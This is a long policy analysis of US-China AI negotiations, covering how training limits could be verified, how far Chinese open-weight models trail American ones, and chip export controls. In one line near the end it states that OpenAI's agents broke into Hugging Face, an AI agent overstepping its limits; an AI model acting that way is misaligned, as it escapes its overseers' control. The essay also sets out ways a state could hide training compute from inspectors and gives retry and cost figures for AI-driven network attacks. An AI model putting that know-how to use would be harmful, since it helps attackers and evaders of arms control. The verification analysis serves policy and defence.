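The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that Beijing may never have meant to stop and only wanted to avoid getting caught. Another explanation is that the 2018 tariff war left Beijing with less goodwill to protect. The dates fit reasonably well, but this too is an inference. Joyce worked for one of the two governments, and no neutral body existed to rule on his charge.

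The promise probably did some good for about two years, while Washington was threatening a penalty and private companies were watching for intrusions. China's word therefore seems to have had some value, but the episode is not evidence that it would have been enough without the threat and the monitoring.

### Unanswered calls and suspended talks

The two defence ministries have had a direct telephone link since 2008, but China has not always agreed to talk. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. The Pentagon said China declined, and China's defence ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Six months earlier, China had cancelled three sets of military talks because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House,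 had visited Taiwan. In 2001, when a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach someone in authority.

American officials think a crisis line matters most when relations are bad, but Chinese officials have often treated contact as something the other side must earn. Messages on the new AI incident channel could therefore go unanswered just when Chinese engineers suspect an American attack, even if its staff have planned well for such a case.

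Beijing applied the same reasoning to arms control. On 17 July 2024 it put off a new round of nuclear talks, eight months after the first formal talks in almost five years, according to The Spokesman-Review's *China suspends nuclear talks with the U.S. over Taiwan arms sales*. Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists the packages Washington had approved since the earlier meeting, including $300 million in parts for F-16 fighters and $360 million in drones and other munitions, both in June. Lin said China would keep talking if the United States respected its "core interests". A State Department spokesman replied that tying nuclear talks to Taiwan "undermines strategic stability".

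Taiwan may not have been the only reason China suspended nuclear arms control talks in July. Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, also pointed to the disappointing results of earlier talks between the two countries' experts. Beijing still agreed in principle to a second round of AI talks a month later, and in November Xi endorsed human control of nuclear weapons. The suspension broke no promise, since China had only stopped discussing new ones. But Washington sells arms to Taiwan in most years, so Beijing will usually have a reason to leave AI talks if it wants one.

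Beijing also accuses Washington of going back on its commitments. Lin complained that Washington had ignored repeated protests and damaged "mutual trust", according to Asia News Network's *Beijing suspends arms control consultations with US* (2024). The dispute over arms sales goes back to a 1982 joint communiqué, in which Washington said it intended to gradually reduce its sales to Taiwan. American officials have said the reduction depended on China's peaceful conduct towards the island, while Beijing treats each large sale as a breach.

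The Iran nuclear agreement, which China had also joined, is a more awkward example for Americans. Trump withdrew the United States in 2018, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to the agreement's limits. A new president can leave an agreement even when inspections show that the other side is complying.

Beijing and Washington are suspicious of each other's motives. Officials in Washington allege that China sends spies to unofficial dialogues on AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). Seth Center, who helped lead the American team in Geneva, complained that China's "scripted" diplomacy does not suit a subject as new as AI. Americans who took part in the Geneva talks also found it hard to tell whether the Chinese delegates had authority to negotiate.

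### How good the checking has to be

Checking doesn't have to catch every violation. It has to make cheating a bad bet. Suppose that a state gains G if it cheats undetected and loses L if the other side catches it, both measured against keeping the agreement. If the probability of detection is p, cheating brings an average return of (1 − p)G − pL. The state does better to comply when that number is below zero, which means when

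**p > G / (G + L)**

If, for illustration, the gain from cheating is G = 3 and the penalty is L = 7, the state complies when the chance of getting caught is above 3/10, or 30 per cent. If the gain rises to G = 21 and the penalty stays the same, the chance has to be above 21/28, or 75 per cent. Patchy monitoring can therefore be enough for a promise about a minor commercial advantage, but a promise not to build a decisive military technology needs much better monitoring. With G still at 21, raising the penalty to L = 49 would bring the required chance back down to 30 per cent.

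The penalty has to be believable, though. In 2015 the threatened penalty was American sanctions. A joint limit on AI may have no court or fine to enforce it, and the most likely penalty is that the other country drops its own restraint and starts racing again.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds that penalty into an economic model of a pause in AI development. Each country values the pause at 2.5, successful cheating at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. A country therefore gains 0.7 if it cheats undetected and loses 1.5 if it is caught, so a detection chance of about 32 per cent is enough to deter cheating. These values are invented, and Gan says no evidence guides the main parameters behind them.

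Inspectors also have to detect a violation early enough for the other country to respond. In Gan's example, a country six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with a leader that has paused. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so after two years the same country would need less than six months. Inspectors would then have to search about twice as intensively to have the same chance of finding the project in time. After roughly 19 months, the monitoring would cost more than the pause is worth to either country. A cheaper method of checking would extend the agreement, while a smaller gap between the two countries would usually shorten it.

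A 32 per cent chance of detection may deter a government that weighs the risks of cheating, but it would not reassure one that fears the other side will cheat anyway, because 68 of every 100 attempts would go undetected. By Gan's formula, cutting that to five in 100 would take about eight times as much monitoring at the start, far more than either country in the example would pay for.

### Incident notices and human control of weapons

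A failure to report an AI incident is fairly easy to discover if the incident harms someone abroad, because the victim sees the damage and private security companies can often trace an intrusion, as they did with Chinese hacking. The two governments could copy the 2015 arrangement and review twice a year how quickly each had answered the other's questions. They could not check for accidents that stayed inside a laboratory. Still, a government usually gains little by hiding an accident, apart from avoiding embarrassment, so even a modest chance of exposure might be enough to persuade it to report. No reporting rule is likely to make a government disclose an accident that would reveal a secret military project.

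Human control of weapons is much harder to verify. Under a 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union had to give up its SS-20 missiles but could keep the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from the warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this case with AI, which lacks a physical measurement that experts on both sides would accept.

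An inspector in a command post could see an officer at a screen but not whether the officer ever rejects the machine's advice, and engineers could change the software after the visit. The oral understanding on military AI that Bessent described after Shenzhen would therefore be almost impossible to check, even if the two governments wrote it down. Exchanging military doctrines or watching each other's exercises would help a little. Otherwise the promise depends on each army's wish to keep its officers in charge, which is probably strong for nuclear weapons and weaker for drones, where a few seconds can decide who wins.

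### Limits on large training runs

A limit on training is easier to check than either army's software, because a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips working for weeks or months. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, divide the task into checking whether declared computers are doing only what their owner says and finding out whether anyone has undeclared ones. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking the chips to searching for secret buildings, since few companies can make the chips and computers spread across many small buildings can be used together. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, ask how small a hidden site must be to escape detection. The table combines the three reviews.

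| Method | What it can detect | How a state could evade it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and tracking | Chips that are missing from declared sites | Hold back chips bought before the count, or divert new ones in transit | Hand counts could start now; full tracking from the factory does not exist |
| Data-centre inspection | Undeclared chips at a known site and, with more access, forbidden work | Use a site that nobody has declared | Ready if governments allow access |
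| Satellites and power monitoring | Large undeclared sites; unexplained activity at declared ones | Use smaller sites, or blend in with other heavy users of electricity | Works for large sites, poorly for small ones |
| Devices attached to chips | Data traffic or power use that does not match the declared work | Disguise the work or tamper with the device | Needs development and testing |
| On-chip mechanisms | A chip in the wrong place or doing the wrong work | Tamper with the chip or extract its secret key | Not secure enough against a determined state |
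| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Secret projects of any size | Use a few loyal people | Ready, but of uncertain effect |

**Chip counts.** One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors, and three companies make the memory they need, so inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. Existing chips are harder to follow. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. Many of the rest belong to smaller companies that investigators could probably identify. About a million chips might still be unaccounted for, which would be enough for a very large secret project if a single owner had them all.

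Inspectors who know how many chips a data centre has can work out how much computing it could have done. For example, 50,000 chips running without a break for 30 days provide 36 million chip-hours. The owner declares what the chips did, and the inspectors rerun a sample of the work to see whether they get the same result. If the unexplained hours are too few for a forbidden training run, the site passes. But the sample may contain a company's most valuable secrets, so the inspectors would need a computer that both governments trusted not to leak them. Baker and colleagues list building one as an unsolved problem.

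**Power monitoring.** Electricity meters at a declared site can show that supposedly idle chips are busy. They are less useful for showing what the chips are doing, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could expose a state that was disguising its work. They prefer to limit how much data can pass between groups of chips. A group could still answer users' questions, which requires little data transfer, but could not efficiently join other groups in a large training run.

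**On-chip mechanisms.** A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering signals from several servers, because each delay indicates its distance from that server. The chip signs each answer with a secret key, so anyone who extracts the key can make another device answer in its place. Other features could record what the chip has run, but older chips may not be secure enough and might need replacing.

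These features also require trust in whoever designed the chip. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the American chip designer Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in a chip made for the Chinese market. American officials would presumably be as suspicious of a Chinese chip with such features. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) explores how to avoid this problem by recording the data entering and leaving a group of chips without relying on a processor that both sides trust. The paper also quotes Vice President Vance, who said he did not know whether to support a pause because China might not join it.

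### How small a secret project could be

Large data centres can be identified in satellite images by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten put the smallest detectable size at about 10 megawatts, the power used by some 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power. A site with 1,000 H100s has similar cooling to a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 fit in a shipping container. One image-recognition program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below it. The 10-megawatt limit comes from that single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. A state could also hide a larger site if it tried, and the researchers cannot rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

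How well the two governments could check a limit on AI training depends on where they set it. Proposals range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations for a single training run. By a rough estimate, 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their rated speed would reach the lower figure in about a month, in a building that satellites would probably miss. Reaching the upper figure would take 100,000 of these chips between nine and ten months. A project that size would be hard to hide, although a state might spread it over many smaller sites. The governments could therefore check a high limit much more confidently than a low one, but a high limit would also allow more powerful models.

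The limit would also have to come down over time, because better methods let developers build the same model with less computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines whether an agreement could also restrict research into such methods. About half of the innovations behind two leading models needed no more computing power than eight H100 chips provide, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. Testing whether an idea still works in a large model takes far more computing power, so inspectors would have a better chance of catching researchers at that stage.

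Scher lists 28 ways to check research, and the first is whistleblowers. A US financial regulator pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for informants' families. These offers would work less well in China, where an engineer would run a far greater risk by reporting a secret state project. An agreement that relied on informants would probably expose American cheating sooner than Chinese cheating.

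Scher and Thiergart thought that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of development, though one type of attached device might take less than two years to design and test. In 2025, Baker and colleagues were fairly optimistic that governments could eventually combine six independent kinds of checks, but warned that cheats could probably evade the technical ones until engineers had made much more progress. Koopmanschap and Barten did not work out how Washington and Beijing would inspect each other. They also did not work out what either government should do after finding a violation, so the deterrence condition has no L term.

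Physical access can make up for some of the missing technology. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would keep inspectors at declared sites at all times. If the inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off, and the inspectors would make sure they stayed off. This would require hardly any new engineering, but Beijing would have to admit foreign inspectors, which it has not offered to do, and Washington would have to make private companies open their data centres to Chinese inspectors.

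## How much can an alliance without China achieve?

Even if Beijing never admits inspectors, the United States and its allies can make rules for their own companies. Those rules could cover the most capable models, because American companies build them. But they would not bind Chinese developers, so they could contain a dangerous capability only until a Chinese model had it too. Most measurements made in 2026 put Chinese models four to seven months behind American ones.

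### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index of general ability. By this measure, from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. The gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Epoch measured the gap by taking the best open-weight model on each day and finding the last date when the leading model was not clearly better. It used a generous test, counting an open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of simulated reruns of the scores. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when Moonshot released it in April. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, already five months old by then, had scored 153.5, but the margins of error overlap, so the two could count as level. When Epoch required the open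 model to score strictly higher, the average gap grew to six months.

Epoch compared open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. The distinction made little difference in spring 2026, because the strongest open-weight models were Chinese and the strongest closed ones were American. It will matter more if other Chinese developers follow Alibaba, which kept the weights of its latest model private. Epoch thinks its figure may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on tests that developers cannot see in advance and American laboratories sometimes hold back their best models.

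AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, covers only hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as an American model released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one five months older. On simulated company networks, where a model has to string many steps together, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek did worse than a seven-month-old American model that was not among the best at hacking in its own time.

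AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the Chinese models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. For open models released between January and September 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

Figueiredo (2026), in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, reported that an AISI official estimated in June that the gap was five to seven months. The later figures in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, are at the upper end of that range.

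| Measure | Open models compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, January–May 2026 (Epoch AI) | The best available each day | 4 months; 6 on the stricter test |
| Short hacking tasks, July (AISI) | GLM-5.2; DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 months; 5 months |
| Attacks on simulated networks, July (AISI) | GLM-5.2; DeepSeek V4-Pro | Just under 7 months; more than 7 |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos, September (Epoch AI) | Open models in general | About 7 months |
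| Hacking index, October (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The October figure does not show that the gap has widened since July, because Epoch and AISI use different tests.

### A hacking ability from April 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

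Suppose the allies are worried about AI that can complete an attack on a company network without human help. Adding AISI's lag of four to seven months to April, one would expect a Chinese open-weight model to be able to do this between August and November 2026.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, before the window opened. It completed "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated network, in one of ten attempts. By that standard, the allies had less than three months from the release of GPT-5.5.

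Kimi K3 was much weaker by stricter standards. UK AISI and CAISI found that it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. They also tested whether it could exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, which would let an attacker take over the target. The best American models ran such code for 20 of the flaws on average. But those American models were the strongest available in July, so Kimi K3 may have been closer to the April models than this comparison suggests.

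Attackers also don't need a reliable model if they can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a one-in-ten chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 65 per cent after ten attempts and about 90 per cent after 22. The one-in-ten figure is very uncertain, and a real company might notice the failed attempts, which the simulated one could not. Retries are cheap, though. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt cost about $85 with the older American models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could afford about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with the older models.

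GLM-5.3 was available within the predicted window. Counting back six to seven months from Epoch's October figure gives mid-March to mid-April, around the time of the April jump, or somewhat earlier if Epoch counts from the model's release. Epoch reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. A victim would only have to click once. This is easier than finding an unknown flaw, since a fix shows where the flaw was, but the attacks are practical and anyone can download the model.

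The prediction was therefore fairly accurate. One open Chinese model had a complete success slightly earlier than predicted, and another could build practical attacks by the end of October. But the independent tests do not show that either fully matched the April models, and AISI had warned that the lag it reported did not predict when open models would repeat the April jump.

### What the chip rules change

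Computing power is the most important reason to expect the American lead to last. Anthropic cites a forecast that the Chinese company Huawei will produce chips with only 4 per cent of the total computing power of Nvidia's in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. Miller (2026), a historian of the chip industry, compares the Chinese memory chip maker CXMT, which faces lighter restrictions, with the processor maker SMIC, which faces tighter ones. CXMT imported many tools and expanded quickly, while SMIC could not keep up with demand. The contrast suggests that controls on chipmaking tools work, although memory and processors are different businesses.

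Chinese developers have partly made up for the shortage with American chips. Miller thinks overseas data centres and smuggled Nvidia chips may supply half or more of China's computing power. Until November 2026, US controls applied to shipments, so a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips could rent time on them in Southeast Asia, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026).

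On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued a rule to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced US chips. It took effect three days later, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know the data centre will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.

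The limit applies to linked data centres together, so an owner cannot avoid it by spreading one customer's work across them. It also covers chips already in place if the owner later rents them to Chinese companies. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the limit covers access through intermediaries, and that exporters must keep records of how data centres check who owns their customers. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Most advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil now also need a licence, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.

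By a rough calculation, a Chinese developer limited to one site with 750 H100s would need seven or eight months to train a model like Kimi K2.5, and about a year to train one like DeepSeek V4-Pro. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, the chips perform about 0.75 × 10²⁴ calculations a month. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. DeepSeek V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴. The developer could still build a model comparable to those of early 2026, but it would fall further behind while it did so. The rule does not affect chips already in China, and Chinese companies had hurried to reserve capacity abroad before it arrived.

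Washington also allows Nvidia to sell some advanced chips to China. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that the H200 was still the best chip Chinese companies could buy with a licence, but that they had ordered few because they were trying to build their own (The Straits Times). The American government takes a share of the revenue, according to Miller, so it has a financial reason to approve sales. Trump has suggested allowing Blackwell sales in two or three years, once those chips are no longer the most advanced (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*). Under this approach, China could keep buying advanced American chips, but only ones that were a few years old.

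Washington began these controls in October 2022, and four years later the gap in models is still only a few months. That may not mean the controls failed, since nobody knows how small the gap would be without them, and Chinese companies had ways around them. If Miller's estimate is right and the Commerce Department enforces the new rule, the gap should begin to widen during 2027. If the gap doesn't widen even with enforcement, chips probably matter less than supporters of the controls think. Investors seem to expect some effect, since shares in Chinese AI companies fell when the rule came out.

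### The dispute over distillation

Anthropic also blames distillation for the narrow gap, accusing Chinese laboratories of "large-scale distillation attacks" that extract American companies' innovations. Anthropic can see suspicious use of its own models that outsiders cannot, but it competes with the companies it accuses. Beijing has mostly attacked its critics' motives, which does not settle whether Chinese developers copied American models. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, for example, accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of "fearmongering".

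The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 trailed by so much on browser attacks. This is plausible, because a developer can copy only what the original model outputs, and American models often refuse to write attacks. But a shortage of computing power or of good training material on hacking could cause the same weakness, so it is not proof of copying.

If Chinese developers depend heavily on copying, American companies can slow them by blocking suspicious accounts or by giving fewer people access to their best models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. These measures will achieve little if the developers rely mostly on their own research. Because few outsiders could use Mythos Preview, how soon a Chinese model matches it is a better test of dependence on copying than how soon one matches a model on general sale.

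### Time and bargaining power

Those who want democracies to agree first and negotiate from a lead expect the lead to give them time and influence. There is fairly good evidence that it gives them time. AISI calls the gap between closed and open models a "preparation time", in which defenders can use the best closed models to repair their systems before attackers can use open models against them, as Firefox's developers did with Mythos Preview.

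But Amodei imagined spending six months of a two-year lead on safety work, which would use up most or all of a lead of only a few months. The most recent measurements don't show the gap growing towards the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes for.

There is less evidence that a lead brings bargaining power. Beijing agreed to talks and an incident channel while it was behind, but it had its own reasons to want them, including the fear of runaway agents. Miller argues that negotiations fail when the two sides disagree about which is stronger. He thinks both governments have grounds to believe their position has improved since the October 2025 trade truce. China saw Trump lose the midterm elections, while Washington still controls the chipmaking tools that China needs. A lead also gives Beijing little reason to make concessions if it expects the lead to be temporary.

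The opposing view is that such a short lead leaves the allies exposed to models they don't govern, and Kimi K3 is the clearest case. UK AISI and CAISI published their warning about it on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. Moonshot still released them, under a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute the model, according to TechInformed.

The time also helps less when victims cannot use it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous abilities openly, who says a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

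The claim that chip controls make Beijing less willing to cooperate on AI safety is harder to support. China's commerce ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied" with the November rule and threatened countermeasures. In September 2025 Washington extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and a month later Beijing imposed sweeping controls on rare earths. Both governments shelved these measures under the truce. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that a bill in Congress to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment would probably be a "pretty big red line" for China.

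These are threats to trade, however, and Xi called for closer coordination on AI on the day the new rule took effect. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research does think AI safety talks have probably become less likely, but she links this to a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China and to infighting in Washington, which has left Beijing unsure "who they can talk to", rather than to the controls themselves.

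Retaliation could still hurt the allies' defences. Chinese restrictions on yttrium, a metal used to make chips and aircraft, have already harmed Japanese companies that supply American industry. Miller reports that Japan warned in October that its companies were months from running out of yttrium.

### What the allies can do alone

The allies could contribute most by governing their own laboratories, since the most dangerous abilities usually appear there first. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face using American models, so a rule that prevented another such escape would protect people even if China never adopted it. Washington has done little of this so far. The Next Web notes that the White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed models for hacking risks but reportedly does not cover open ones. The November rule also repealed a never-enforced Biden-era control on exporting certain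 model weights.

Allies can share defences without China's agreement. They could give more software developers early access to the best closed models, and make hospitals and power companies among the first to get help. The Firefox result suggests a cheaper measure, which is to shorten the time between publishing a security fix and delivering it to users. That would help against attacks by Chinese models, American models or people.

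Allies can also set test standards without China, and UK AISI and CAISI have shown that allies can test a Chinese model themselves. But before Moonshot released the model's weights, the two bodies could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted it. They based the model's overall hacking score on a single set of tasks. Once a developer has published a model, outsiders can examine it for as long as they like, but any warning then comes too late to prevent its release.

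Allied governments could also regulate the companies that run Chinese models for customers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which is too large for an ordinary computer, so a criminal might rent access to it. A cloud company in an allied country could check its customers and watch for attacks. This would not stop a well-funded gang with its own servers, or a gang that rented servers outside the alliance.

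The allies cannot make a Chinese developer delay a release. Z.ai chose to delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights, but no allied government could have ordered the delay or made it last until vulnerable organisations had repaired their systems.
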